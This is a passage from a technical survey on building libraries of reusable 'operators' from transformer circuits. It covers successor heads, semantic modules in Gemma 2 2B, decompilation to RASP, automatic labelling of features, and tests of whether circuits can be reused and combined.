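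Five prompts are too few to establish this, and Udell set a higher standard than most papers do. He also didn't use contrasting prompts. Marks and colleagues compared singular and plural versions of their agreement prompts, which cancels out whatever the two versions share. Udell's score was the model's loss on a single text, so features that affect almost every prediction could rank highly. Still, the result is a warning for anyone extracting operators from GPT-2 small, because an operator depends on the connections between features, and those may explain very little even when the features look sensible.

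### Smaller circuits with learned masks

Part of the trouble comes from scoring each feature separately and keeping those above a threshold, which overlooks whether features matter only in combination or are redundant. The Gemma report instead selects features together with a learned mask. Training starts with all the features and gradually switches some off, and the mask is optimized to keep the circuit's score close to the full model's.

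The researchers also used fewer SAEs. They placed four on the residual stream of Gemma 9B, about ten layers apart, and left out the reconstruction errors. When a circuit includes these errors, a worse SAE can appear to give a smaller circuit, because more of the information passes through the error node. One of their circuits reached 95 per cent faithfulness with fewer than 20 features. On all their tasks, masks recovered more of the model's performance than integrated gradients did with the same number of features. In a task about Python dictionaries, integrated gradients never recovered more than half of that performance. However, integrated gradients sometimes did slightly better on completeness.

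That dictionary task produced something close to an operator with a testable condition. When code looks up a name in a dictionary, the model has to predict either the stored value or an error message. The circuit relied on features for repeated tokens, so the model predicted a value if the name had appeared before and an error otherwise. The researchers then tested a dictionary in which the name "Ethan" appeared as a value but not as a key, and Gemma gave 66 per cent probability to a number and 8 per cent to the error message. The right condition for the entry is therefore "the name appeared earlier", which is broader than the rule a programmer would expect, that the name is a key.

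Because the circuit uses so few SAEs, it shows what information the model needs at four points, but not how or where the model computed it, and it includes no heads. For the indirect-object task, every possible name needs its own feature in each SAE just to be carried forward, which made the circuit large and hard to read. A builder could use a mask to find a short list of features and then apply the methods for attention scores to the layers in between, but the report includes no attempt at this.

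## Turning circuits into named operators

Tracing circuits for a hundred prompts produces a hundred graphs, in which the same step may appear many times under different labels. Turning these graphs into a library requires matching parts across them, grouping the parts that recur together, merging duplicates, and writing an entry for each group. Researchers have tried each of these steps, though mostly on different models and materials, and there is no standard procedure yet.

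### Matching, grouping and merging

Matching is easy when every circuit uses the same SAEs. Features and heads keep the same numbers from one prompt to the next, so a program can find the shared parts by comparing lists. This misses cases where the model does the same thing with different features. One circuit might contain a feature from layer 6 and another its near-copy from layer 7. Because of absorption, one circuit might have a feature for "short" where others have one for "starts with S". Comparing the features' directions will find the near-copies. Features related by absorption can point in quite different directions, so the builder has to check whether they have the same effect on the next part of the circuit.

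A simple way to find parts that belong together is to count how often they appear in the same circuit. If $p(u)$ is the share of circuits that contain feature $u$, and $p(u,v)$ the share that contain both $u$ and $v$, then

$$\text{lift}(u,v)=\frac{p(u,v)}{p(u)\,p(v)}$$

compares the count with what chance would give. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two features each appear in 20 of 100 circuits. If they were unrelated, they would appear together in about 4. If they appear together in 18, the lift is 4.5, and they are good candidates for a group. A feature that appears in every circuit has a lift of exactly 1 with everything, so it doesn't pull unrelated parts together.

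The result depends heavily on the prompts. If they all ask for the capital of a country, the features for countries and for capitals will always appear together, and counting how often they appear can't separate them. The prompts need to include different questions about the same country and the same question about different countries.

Deciding which groups to merge into one entry is partly a matter of judgement. Kissane and colleagues found hundreds of induction features, each for a different word, and a single entry could cover them all by treating the word as a variable. One reasonable rule is to merge two groups if one description predicts the outputs of both and ablating either one harms performance on the same kinds of prompt. The entry can then list any remaining differences as conditions, such as the longer match that head 5.1 of GPT-2 small needs.

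### Concept and relation modules in Gemma 2 2B

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, used prompts that vary in this way. They asked Gemma 2 2B for the capital, currency and language of ten countries, and for the Spanish, French and German translations of 11 English words. A third task used eight verbs and five relations, such as past tense and first letter. Each prompt started with a few solved examples, and the model answered every question correctly.

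For each prompt, they recorded the features of a residual-stream SAE at every layer and kept those that were among the five most active at any token. They then connected two features in neighbouring layers if their activations rose and fell together across the prompt:

$$\rho\big(f_i^{(\ell)},\,f_j^{(\ell+1)}\big)>0.9$$

Here $\rho$ is the Pearson correlation over the prompt's tokens, and $f_i^{(\ell)}$ is the activation of feature $i$ in layer $\ell$. Finally, they removed features active on more than 1 per cent of tokens in a large body of text. This left separate pieces, each a chain or web of features running through several layers.

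A high correlation here means only that two features are active on the same tokens. It helps group near-copies from successive layers, but it doesn't identify the heads or MLPs that connect them.

Deng and colleagues ablated each piece in turn and found that two or three usually affected the prediction much more than the rest. They separated concepts from relations by taking the features that these pieces had in common across prompts. If $C(c,r)$ is the selected piece for concept $c$ and relation $r$, then

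$$M_{\text{China}}=\bigcap_{r} C(\text{China},r),\qquad M_{\text{capital}}=\bigcap_{c} C(c,\text{capital})$$

The most influential China pieces from the capital and currency prompts were identical. For the verb task, however, the researchers got the best results by keeping a separate piece for each prompt. They chose the pieces by hand, using rules that differed between tasks. They think a simple algorithm could replace this step, but leave that to future work.

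Ablating the China module on the question about China's capital made the model name other capitals, most often Madrid. Ablating the capital module instead produced various words, including "China", "Beijing" and "Shanghai". To swap one module for another, the researchers set the first module's features to zero and increased the second's in proportion to their highest recorded activation. They tested the swaps on reworded prompts and counted a swap as successful if the model answered the question that the new modules implied.

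| Task | Swap the concept | Swap the relation | Swap both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country facts | 96% | 93% | 90% |
| Translation | 75% | 98% | 64% |
| Verbs | 48% | 23% | 19% |

Swapping both modules on a question about China's currency, for example, made the model answer "English", the official language of Nigeria. Using only the single most influential feature for each concept and relation gave 83, 83 and 75 per cent on the country task. The full groups of features did clearly better, but single features produced most of the effect.

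The verb average combines very different results. Swapping in the relation for first letters worked 81 per cent of the time, while swaps to synonyms, antonyms and the past tense never worked. Deng and colleagues suggest that such broad relations may depend more on attention heads. The verb modules also affected other tasks, so a library would be wrong to list them as self-contained steps. Ablating them lowered accuracy on country facts to 73 per cent, whereas ablating the country modules did not affect the verb task and lowered translation accuracy by only 7 points.

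The country modules behave much better, but they aren't operators yet. One module determines which country the answer is about, and the other determines what kind of fact to give. The step from "China" and "capital" to "Beijing" is still missing, and a builder would have to find the heads and MLPs that perform it.

### Writing an entry: successor heads

Successor heads, which turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" or "5" into "6", come closer to a complete entry. In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) studied them using their weights, SAE features and behavior on ordinary text.

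#### The weights test

The test follows a token $t$ through the shortest relevant path in the model:

$$\text{scores}(t)=W_U\,W_O W_V\,\text{MLP}_0(W_E\,t)$$

$W_E$ turns the token into its embedding, $\text{MLP}_0$ is the first MLP, and $W_U$ converts the head's output into a score for every possible next token. If $t$ is "Monday", the head passes when "Tuesday" scores higher than any other day. Gould and colleagues ran this test on numbers up to 200, number words, ordinals such as "first", letters, and days and months with their abbreviations. A head counts as a successor head if it passes on more than half of the tokens. Numbers make up about two thirds of the basic list, so a head could qualify on them alone. The scores for each series are therefore more informative than the total.

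Successor heads appear in models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Llama 2 families, ranging from 31 million to 12 billion parameters. In Pythia-1.4B, head 12.0 scored eight times as high as the next best head. Some models lack a successor head, apparently including GPT-2 Large.

#### What the head reads

The head can handle so many series because the model represents an item's place separately from the series it belongs to. Gould and colleagues trained two linear maps, one to extract the place and the other the series. Adding the place from "February" to the series from "Monday" should then give "Tuesday", the second day. On held-out pairs of tokens, the combined vector always decoded to the right item. The place map also worked on most Roman numerals, which were not in the training data. The main exceptions were I, V and X, which are also letters.

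When the researchers passed these combined vectors through the successor head, it produced the right next item for 90 per cent of the held-back pairs but only 12.5 per cent of the Roman numeral ones. Evidently, a vector can decode to the right token and still lack something the head uses, or contain something that interferes with its output.

To study the place information, they trained a small SAE with 512 features on the output of the first MLP. For each number, they looked for the feature whose removal most reduced the probability of the next number. Numbers with the same last digit tended to have the same most important feature, and on average 58.5 per cent of the numbers in each group shared the most common one. Averaging over 100 training runs gave ten features, $f_0$ to $f_9$, one for each last digit. The feature $f_2$ is present in "2", "32" and "172", and also in "February", "second"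 and "twelve".

These features could have been an artifact of the SAE, so the researchers looked for them in two other ways. They trained a linear classifier to read off a number's last digit, and its directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.71 with the SAE features. The classifier also gave the right digit for 94 of 102 tokens from other series. The activity of some neurons in the first MLP also peaked every ten numbers.

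#### Changing the digit

If the head really uses these features, replacing one with another should change its answer. Gould and colleagues tried this with vectors such as

$$\text{MLP}_0(W_E\,\text{"fifth"})-k f_5+k f_7$$

where $k$ depends on how strongly the original vector contains $f_5$. The result should look like "seventh" to the head, and the head did favour "eighth". When the new digit was higher than the old one, such edits worked in 89 per cent of cases for the numbers 20 to 29 and 53 per cent for months.

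Edits to a lower digit mostly failed. The head gives higher scores to items after the successor than to items before it, and changing the digit doesn't overcome this. For instance, replacing the 5 in "35" with a 3 tended to produce a number in the forties instead of the thirties. The ten features show no such preference for larger numbers, so the head must also use other information.

Steering with the features didn't work for days or letters. Even for months they fit imperfectly, since $f_1$ acts like "November", the eleventh month, rather than "January". Describing the head as "add one to the last digit" would therefore cover only part of what it does.

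#### The head in ordinary text

On 128 passages from a large text collection, Gould and colleagues removed the head's direct contribution to the output and checked where predictions got worse. Succession accounted for 38 per cent of the head's benefit. The head also completes acronyms, such as "MT" after "Microsoft Test Manager (", copies earlier tokens, and promotes items that come later in a series but not next. About 29 per cent of the benefit fitted none of these descriptions. However, on all 64 prompts that continued a numbered list, the head contributed more to the right answer than any other head.

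All this fits into one entry:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Name | Next item in an ordered series |
| Components | First MLP and head 12.0 of Pythia-1.4B |
| Input | A token for an item, such as "5" or "March" |
| Output | A higher score for the next item |
| Features | Ten last-digit features, and other information about size |
| Condition | The head attends to the item; the weights test does not cover when it does |
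| Tested range | Numbers to 200, number words to "twenty", ordinals to "tenth", days, months, letters |
| Exceptions | Digit features do not steer days or letters; edits to a lower digit mostly fail |
| Other jobs | Acronyms, copying, later items in a series |
| Evidence | Weights, SAE features, edits, ablation on ordinary text |

The condition is the weakest line because the test covers the OV map and assumes that the head attends to the item. A builder would have to analyse the QK map to say when the model counts upwards and when it repeats a number.

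*Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability* proposes a fixed format for such records, the Manifestation Unit Protocol. It has six fields: an identifier, the concepts associated with the component, its relations to other components, numerical statistics, guidance for interventions and, for attention heads, measurements of where they attend. A program fills them in, and users can search the records in ordinary language.

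Searching only the concepts and relations worked better than searching all six fields. The researchers asked the system for GPT-2 small heads involved in the indirect-object task and counted how many of the known ones were in the top 30 results. The narrower search found 41 per cent of them, while the six-field search found about 20 per cent, no better than picking 30 of the 144 heads at random. A library should probably keep the full record but search only part of it.

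### Decompiling small transformers into programs

A table like this still describes the step in words, so two builders could interpret it differently. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* removes much of this ambiguity by turning a whole trained transformer into a program. RASP is a programming language with operations that resemble those of a transformer. The paper's version, Decompiled RASP (D-RASP), has one operation that scores pairs of positions, as a QK map does, and another that averages information using those scores. Two more operations correspond to the MLPs and the final prediction.

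#### Exact translation

The translation begins with the fact that the first residual stream is a sum of a token embedding and a position embedding. If $E$ and $P$ are the matrices of these embeddings, and $W_{QK}$ is the QK map of a first-layer head, its attention score splits into four parts with the matrices

$$E^\top W_{QK}E,\qquad E^\top W_{QK}P,\qquad P^\top W_{QK}E,\qquad P^\top W_{QK}P$$

The first has a row and a column for every token, so a reader can look up how strongly one token attends to another. The other three do the same for tokens and positions. Later layers work the same way, with a separate variable for every route that information could have taken through the earlier heads. The program gives exactly the same outputs as the transformer if a fixed linear operation can replace each layer normalisation.

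The number of routes grows very fast. The full program for a model with four layers of four heads, trained to find the most frequent character in a string, has 16,201,616 lines. GPT-2 small would have $13^{12}$ routes, or about 23 trillion, from the token embeddings through the heads.

#### Pruning and primitives

The researchers prune in stages with a learned mask, much as Ahmad and colleagues did for the parts of heads, and never write out the full program. Pruning reduced the 16-million-line program to three lines. A one-layer model trained on the same task started with a 56-line program and ended with an equivalent three-line program.

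The next step replaces the remaining learned matrices with primitives from a fixed library. One primitive selects positions with the same token, and another selects the previous position. For MLPs, one primitive keeps only the largest entry of a vector. The researchers keep a replacement if the program still behaves like the model. When no primitive fits, they simplify the matrix or inspect it by hand.

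For a model trained to copy a string with no repeated tokens, every operation was a primitive. The program is induction, in which the first head's step is the "previous position" primitive and the second head's step is the "same token" primitive. The method found this program without anyone specifying induction in advance. The program works for any position in the string, whereas a circuit made from a particular prompt has separate nodes for each position.

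Another model had learned which symbols may come next in a string of nested brackets, with at most four open at once. Its program allows a new opening bracket only if

$$\#\text{open}-\#\text{closed}<4\times\#\text{start}$$

Multiplying by the start token's count serves a purpose even though the token appears exactly once in every string. Attention weights add up to one, so the head can output only the proportion of each symbol, not its count. The start token's proportion is the share that corresponds to a single symbol, which gives the model a unit for comparison.

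#### Where it worked

The researchers trained the models on inputs shorter than 50 tokens and checked whether they could handle inputs of 51 to 150 tokens. They counted a decompilation as successful if, on at least 90 per cent of inputs, the program matched the model's predictions at every position that mattered.

| Type of task | Models that handled longer inputs | Models that did not |
|---|---|---|
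| Algorithmic tasks, such as copying and sorting | 8 of 8 tasks decompiled | 0 of 3 |
| Formal languages, such as nested brackets | 9 of 14 decompiled | 0 of 3 |

The researchers take the failures in the last column as evidence that those models contain no short program. This is plausible, because a model that has learned a general rule should work on longer inputs. However, the method also failed on five languages on which the models did generalise, so a failure could come from the method. In the bracket language with a depth limit of three, for example, a linear operation could not replace the layer normalisation.

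A fixed library makes naming consistent, because "same token" always refers to the same matrix. However, it covers only operations that someone has put into it, and a token-by-token matrix for GPT-2 small would have about 2.5 billion entries. Replacing the tokens with SAE features would connect this method to the QK tables described earlier, but that combination is still a proposal.

### Choosing and checking names

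People who build operators from SAE features usually get the names from a language model, which writes a short description of each feature based on the texts that activate it most. Deng and colleagues found these descriptions unreliable. None of the pieces from prompts about Spain had a description that mentioned Spain, some features for "beautiful" had descriptions about Scotland, and some for translation languages had descriptions about programming. A keyword search for "Spain" would have missed the features that made the model answer questions about Spain.

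#### Automatic labels for attribution graphs

Naming a group of features is a larger task than naming one feature, and labeling a single attribution graph can take a researcher one or two hours. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, automated this for Gemma 2 2B with GPT-5 mini. GPT-5 mini first describes each feature from five texts and the tokens that the feature promotes or suppresses. It then uses these descriptions to sort the 50 most influential features into named groups. It assigns the remaining features in batches, then merges equivalent groups and removes irrelevant ones. Labeling a small graph costs about 5 cents, and labeling one with 585 features costs about 60 cents.

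They compared the results with human labels on 15 graphs, using two tests. In one, a language model had to pick which of ten features, given their descriptions, belonged to a group. In the other, it had to pick which five of ten texts activated the group.

| Groups | Right feature | Right texts |
|---|---|---|
| Made by people | 66.6% | 81.8% |
| Automatic, top 50 features | 80.8% | 81.7% |
| Automatic, all features | 93.4% | 83.2% |
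| Random | 22.1% | 54.7% |

The automatic method's advantage on the first test is less impressive than it looks, because the method groups features by their descriptions and the test checks whether the descriptions in a group resemble each other. People may also group features by their place in the graph, which this test doesn't measure. The two approaches were about equal on the second test, which uses actual texts.

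Stronger evidence comes from 100 prompts such as "The capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model has to work out the state before it can name the capital, and the method found a group for this intermediate step in 97 cases. Setting those groups to zero lowered the probability of the right answer and doubling them raised it, so the groups affected the answer as well as having plausible labels. On arithmetic, though, the labels were too coarse to capture the structure that earlier research had found.

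Patel and colleagues also tell the language model to judge similarity relative to the prompt. On the Dallas question, it might put several Southern states into one group and give Texas its own. This makes a single graph easier to read, but the groups are harder to reuse in a library because a question about Atlanta would need a separate group for Georgia. The builder would have to match the underlying features again before merging the groups. The method also ignores each feature's layer and position, so it can group features with similar descriptions even if they have different functions.

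#### The vocabulary behind the labels

A labelling method can only give a component the right name if that name is among its options. This limited the first trial of the Manifestation Unit Protocol on GPT-2 small, in which the researchers correlated 48 grammatical concepts with each head's attention weights and recovered only 3 of the 16 heads with known roles. They recovered 13 when they replaced these concepts with four labels based on where a head attends: to the token that induction would copy, the indirect object, the previous token or the current token.

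The improvement makes sense, since a head that always attends to the previous token will do so whether that token is a noun, a verb or a comma. But the test also favours the new labels, because the 16 reference heads came from published work on induction and the indirect-object task, and two of the four labels describe exactly those roles. The result confirms that the old vocabulary was unsuitable, but does not show how well the four labels would describe the other 128 heads.

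It also doesn't establish that the labelled heads cause the behaviour. The researchers took 30 heads retrieved for the indirect-object task, ran the model on altered prompts, and replaced those heads' outputs with the ones from the original prompts. This restored 41 per cent of the model's preference for the right name, compared with 23 per cent for 30 random heads. The group therefore mattered, but the researchers found no significant evidence that their fields picked out individual heads with a causal role.

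#### Names that claim too much

Each kind of test supports a different kind of name. If a feature's description helps someone predict which texts will activate it, the description is good evidence about the input but little evidence about what the model does next. An ablation can show that a group matters for an answer, but not which of the steps behind that answer the group carries out. A name like "finds the state" describes a computation, so it needs evidence that changing the city changes the state in the expected way.

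Naming a module after the prompts it came from can easily be misleading. Deng and colleagues extracted one module from prompts about the verb "sink", but it may represent words that begin with "s". When they swapped it into questions about the past tense of "break" and "hide", the model answered "sought" and "slid".

Components with several functions cause a related problem. In an image classifier that the protocol's developers also studied, one filter responded strongly to dogs and weakly to cats. A list of "cat filters" included it, and amplifying the filters on that list sometimes increased the classifier's confidence that the image showed a dog. Selecting only filters whose strongest association was the target class raised the success rate of such edits from 59 to 76 per cent. An entry should therefore rank a component's functions and give their strengths, so that users can see whether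 the entry is named after the main one.

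## Testing whether operators can be reused and combined

An entry can be accurately named and well supported but still describe something the model does only on the prompts used to find it. Calling an operator "reusable" can mean any of four things, and each needs a different test.

| Claim | Test | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| The same parts serve different inputs of one task | Trace a circuit for each prompt, count the parts that recur, and ablate them | Few parts recur, or removing them does no harm |
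| The same parts serve different tasks | Compare the circuits of related and unrelated tasks, and ablate one task's circuit while testing another | Unrelated tasks share as many parts as related ones |
| Parts from two tasks combine to do a third | Join the parts and test a task that neither set can do alone | Adding random parts works just as well |
| The operator exists in another model | Repeat the search there, or move the parts across | The search finds nothing, or the moved parts have no effect |

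Most of the evidence comes from circuits, and a circuit can contain several operators. Two circuits may therefore overlap even if their tasks share only one step.

### Different inputs of one task

Most circuit methods average their scores over many prompts, which assumes that the model handles them all the same way. In *Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Tassis and colleagues (2026) argue that circuits differ between prompts even within a single task, and that averaging hides these differences.

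Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, measured how large the differences are. They used 1,000 prompts for each of six tasks: two-digit addition, true-or-false logic, the indirect-object task, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and an easy and a hard set of science exam questions. They tested five models with 2.6 to 4 billion parameters from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families.

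They scored every part of the model on every prompt and kept the top 10 per cent as that prompt's circuit, $C_i$. The task's circuit, $S$, contains the parts that appear in at least half of the $n$ prompt circuits. Reuse is the average share of a prompt's circuit that also belongs to the task's circuit:

$$\text{Reuse}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|S\cap C_i|}{|C_i|}$$

They then ablated the task's circuit and tested the model on new prompts. Necessity is the accuracy lost minus the loss from ablating the same number and kind of random parts, divided by the model's normal accuracy. The specificity gap is the accuracy lost from ablating a task's own circuit minus the average loss from ablating the other five tasks' circuits.

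Li and Subramani used two scoring methods throughout. EAP-IG is a version of the integrated gradients that Marks and colleagues used. RelP uses a gradient computed under simplified rules, such as keeping the attention patterns fixed.

| Parts | Scoring method | Median reuse | Average necessity | Average specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLPs | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.56 | 0.7 points |
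| Heads and MLPs | RelP | 78.4% | 0.11 | 5.4 points |
| MLP neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 0.49 | 29.4 points |
| MLP neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 0.50 | 26.8 points |

Whole heads and MLPs recur reliably, but in some models these units are so large that recurrence was almost inevitable. Gemma 2 2B has 26 MLPs, and the average circuit EAP-IG found for an addition prompt contained 23.7 of them and 0.3 heads. Each MLP has 9,216 neurons, so two prompts can share an MLP but use quite different parts of it. The necessity scores for the Gemma models are also hard to interpret, because too few MLPs remain outside the circuit to form a matching random set for comparison.

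Very few single neurons recur. Ablating those that do still caused a large loss on most tasks, but they are only a small part of what the model uses on any one prompt.

Li and Subramani repeated the experiment on Gemma 2 2B with residual-stream SAEs to test whether SAE features were a good compromise. With EAP-IG, average reuse was 17.3 per cent for features and 9.4 per cent for neurons, compared with more than 90 per cent for heads and MLPs on every task. Most of the difference between features and neurons came from addition, where reuse was 41 per cent for features and 4 per cent for neurons. Feature splitting doesn't seem to explain the low scores, since SAEs with four times as many features gave the same or slightly lower reuse on the three tasks tested.

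A count of shared features can miss the features a task depends on, as the indirect-object task shows. The model still answered every prompt correctly after the researchers ablated the 256 features that its circuits shared. When they instead ablated each prompt's own top features, the log probability of the right name fell by 12 to 20, making the name at least 160,000 times less likely. They conclude that the shared features represent the sentence template, while the features that identify the name differ from prompt to prompt.

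A library could have a single entry for copying a name, with the name as a variable, if the same head copies "Mary" and "John" and its QK and OV maps treat the two names' features alike. A reuse score based on feature indices would be low whether or not these conditions hold, because the two names have different features.

### Different tasks

A reusable operator should appear in the tasks that need it and be absent from the others. Li and Subramani found little sign of this for whole heads and MLPs. When they used EAP-IG to find each task's circuit, performance on a task fell almost as much from ablating another task's circuit as from ablating its own.

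Changing the scoring method changed the circuit more than changing the task did. EAP-IG circuits for different tasks had an average Jaccard overlap (the number of parts in both circuits divided by the number in either) of 0.56. The EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had an overlap of only 0.23.

High overlap between the circuits for unrelated tasks would make a library much less useful. If the circuits for addition and for science questions contain the same parts, an auditor who finds those parts active can't tell from them which step the model is carrying out. An engineer who edits them to fix addition will probably damage the science answers too. The overlap also isn't evidence that the tasks share an algorithm, because parts that every task needs will appear in every circuit, however the model solves each task.

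In Llama-3.2-3B, 14 MLPs and three attention heads belonged to all six circuits. One of the heads gave 7.9 times as much attention to the start of the text as to the body of the prompt, while the other two attended to relevant tokens in every task. Li and Subramani suggest that parts like these may do general-purpose work worth studying for its own sake. A library could then list them once, under a general condition, instead of repeating them in each task's entry.

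Addition was an exception. Li and Subramani took the parts that were in the circuit of every addition prompt and excluded any that were also in another task's circuit. Ablating the remaining parts eliminated 95 per cent of the model's accuracy on addition and 25 per cent of its accuracy on the other tasks.

SAE features did much better than heads and MLPs on this test. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating a task's own features removed, on average, 28.3 per cent more of its normal accuracy than ablating another task's features. Neurons gave about the same gap, but the feature circuits were roughly a tenth the size of the neuron circuits, averaging 226 features. Features are therefore a better unit for a library than whole heads and MLPs, if the builder can group the features that do the same job on different inputs.

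#### Repairing one task with heads from another

Overlap is stronger evidence when it leads to a prediction that researchers can test by changing the model. In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) tested such a prediction in GPT-2 Medium, which is larger than GPT-2 small. They compared the indirect-object task with a coloured-objects task, in which a prompt might list a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, then ask for the pencil's colour.

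On the indirect-object task, one group of heads detects that a name has appeared twice. Inhibition heads then write a signal that steers later heads, called mover heads, away from the repeated name, and the mover heads copy the other name. On the colour task, the model also detects a repeated word ("pencil") and uses many of the same mover heads to copy the answer. Between these two steps, however, it relies on content gatherer heads, which bring information about the question to the last token.

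Of the 32 heads that appeared in either circuit, 25 (78 per cent) appeared in both. Two random sets of this size from the model's 384 heads would share about two. But some heads may be important for every task, so comparing the overlap with chance is a weak test. Merullo and colleagues partly address this by noting that the greater-than circuit in GPT-2 small shares essentially no heads or steps with the indirect-object circuit. Their count also leaves out MLPs, which accounted for much of the overlap that Li and Subramani found.

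GPT-2 Medium always chose one of the three listed colours but was right only 49.6 per cent of the time. The inhibition heads were active, but they spread their signal over all the colours. Merullo and colleagues forced three inhibition heads and a negative mover head to attend only to the two wrong colours. A negative mover head lowers the score of whatever it attends to. The intervention raised accuracy to 93.7 per cent and caused no new mistakes.

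The researchers had to know the right answer to identify the wrong colours, so this method can't repair the model in practice. Changing only the negative mover head raised accuracy to 78.1 per cent, which is unsurprising because that head directly lowers the scores of wrong answers. Changing only the inhibition heads raised accuracy to 81.5 per cent, and this is better evidence because the mover heads then paid less attention to the wrong colours, as expected from the indirect-object circuit. The operator "steer later heads away from this token" therefore works on both tasks, although the model applies it properly on only one.

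Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2026) suggest in *Are Formal and Functional Linguistic Mechanisms Dissociated in Language Models?* that tasks about linguistic form, such as grammar, share a set of mechanisms, although not every task needs all of them.

#### A claimed analogy circuit in Gemma 2 2B

*Mechanistic Interpretability of Analogical Reasoning in Gemma-2-2B*, a small study self-published in March 2026, reports a set of 180 features for reasoning by analogy. These are the transcoder features that appeared in the attribution graphs for all five of the study's prompts, which included "Paris is to France as Berlin is to" and "Doctor is to hospital as teacher is to". One of the 180 was automatically labeled "analogies".

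The study has some useful controls. Two of the prompts are not about capitals, so the shared features can't all represent geography. The researchers also suppressed very common features with labels about computer code and legal text, which did not change the answers the model had given with high confidence. Suppressing four features with labels about analogies or comparisons made all five answers wrong, and the prompts about capitals then produced "France".

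However, all five prompts use the same template, and three of them start with "Paris is to France". Many of the shared features may simply respond to this wording, and some have labels such as "the word 'to'". To rule that out, the researchers would need to test sentences that use "is to" without making an analogy, as well as analogies phrased differently. They would also need to count how many features five unrelated prompts share.

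Most of the steering experiments targeted features that the researchers had traced separately for each prompt, and none tested the 180 features as a set. Suppressing the traced features one at a time changed the answer for one of nine features on the Berlin prompt and four of ten on the Rome prompt. All five are in the last two layers, and the new answer was always "the". This shows that the five features affect the output, but not that they carry out any part of an analogy. The count of 180 is also hard to check, because the study's breakdown by layer accounts for only 50 features.

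The four features with labels about analogies or comparisons are the most promising candidates for a library. Testing them on analogies with different wording would take little effort.

### Combining circuits

Deng and colleagues tested combination in a pretrained model to a limited extent by swapping country and relation modules. Mondorf and colleagues tested it more directly, but on a 58-million-parameter transformer they had trained only to edit strings. The model processes the whole input string before it generates the output, and it learned ten operations, such as copying or reversing a string.

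For each operation, they trained a mask that keeps some of the individual numbers in the attention and MLP outputs and replaces the rest with their averages. Their faithfulness score is 1 when the circuit's predictions are identical to the full model's. The circuits for single-string operations scored above 0.94 on their own tasks.

A circuit can get a misleadingly high score on another task when the two tasks' correct outputs overlap. For example, copying "ABCD" gives "ABCD", and swapping its first and last letters gives "DBCA", so the middle letters are the same. When tested on the swap task, the copy circuit continued to copy. Its faithfulness was 0.64 over all tokens but 0.01 on the tokens where the correct outputs differ.

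Overlap between circuits was also a poor predictor of whether they could do each other's tasks. Most pairs shared 20 to 30 per cent of the parts found in either circuit. The circuits for reversing, swapping and shifting shared 36 to 42 per cent, yet they did worse on one another's tasks than many pairs with less overlap. The copy circuit looks more like a reusable operator. It is the smallest circuit, the others contain most of its parts, and several of them can also copy.

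To combine two circuits, Mondorf and colleagues kept every part that belonged to either one and set everything else to its average value on the first circuit's task. The table shows the accuracy of some of these combined circuits.

| Task | "ABCD" becomes | First circuit alone | Second circuit alone | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Echo | ABCDD | Repeat: cannot do it | Reverse: cannot do it | 78% |
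| Shift | BCDA | Swap: below 33% | Reverse: below 33% | 33% |
| Copy | ABCD | Repeat: 90% | Reverse: 0% | 80% |
| Reverse | DCBA | Swap: 27% | Reverse: 96% | 45% |

The echo result is the most interesting because the union of the repeat and reverse circuits can do a task that neither can do alone. This is somewhat plausible, since the repeat circuit writes the string in order and the reverse circuit starts with the last letter, which is the one that echo adds. But the full model could already do the echo task, so the union may succeed just because it includes more of the model's parts. Adding the same number of random parts to the repeat circuit instead would show whether the reverse circuit's particular parts matter.

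The losses in the last two rows matter as much for a library of operators. Adding the swap circuit cut accuracy on reversing from 96 to 45 per cent, which would not happen if operators worked like functions in a program. A union of circuits also doesn't specify which operation should come first, so it is a crude way to combine steps that depend on order. Setting the removed parts to zero instead of their averages produced noticeably different circuits, so the circuits also depend on the method.

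### Primitive vectors

Adding vectors to the residual stream is another way to combine operations, and it doesn't require a circuit. Lippl, McGee and colleagues (2026) did this with reasoning models in *AlgoTrace*. Most of their experiments used Microsoft's Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model much larger than those in the rest of the pipeline. The main task was to find the shortest route through a set of cities (the travelling salesperson problem).

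They recorded the residual stream at layer 17 while Phi-4 wrote out its reasoning, then sorted the vectors into 50 clusters. GPT-4o labelled each cluster from samples of the surrounding text. One cluster, for example, appeared where the model applied the rule of always going to the nearest city.

To turn cluster $c$ into a primitive vector, they averaged what 35 attention heads write on the tokens in that cluster. They had chosen these heads for their effect on tasks that the model learns from examples in the prompt. If $\bar z_h(c)$ is the average output of head $h$, then

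$$v_c=\frac{1}{35}\sum_{h}\bar z_h(c),\qquad \tilde x_t=x_t+\alpha\,v_c$$

where $\tilde x_t$ is the residual stream after the injection. A positive $\alpha$ should encourage the operation, and a negative one should discourage it.

| What the researchers measured | Matching vector | Next strongest vector |
|---|---|---|
| Share of routes that follow the nearest-city rule | Nearest neighbour: up 56% | Compare and verify: up 38% |
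| Number of different routes | Generate path: up 144% | Nearest neighbour: up 72% |
| When the first distance calculation appears | Compute distance: 87% earlier | Generate path: 76% earlier |
| When the final answer appears | Final answer: 82% earlier | Compute distance: 47% earlier |

Each number in the table is the largest effect across six layers and all the positive strengths tested. The matching vector always had the largest effect, which supports the labels, but the side effects were large. These side effects may occur because the vectors are plain averages, so they also contain whatever the 35 heads write on most tokens. Subtracting the "compute distance" vector made the model less likely to calculate a distance.

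Lippl and colleagues tested whether adding the vectors for two simple tasks lets a model do a task that combines them. One task is to name the last node of a path, and the other is to name the node with the higher reward. The combined task is to name the most rewarding node among those at the end of a path. Llama-3-8B could do this with examples in the prompt but not without them. Injecting the sum of the two vectors raised its accuracy without examples almost to the level it reached with them. This worked in only some of the other models, so adding vectors isn't a general way to combine operations.

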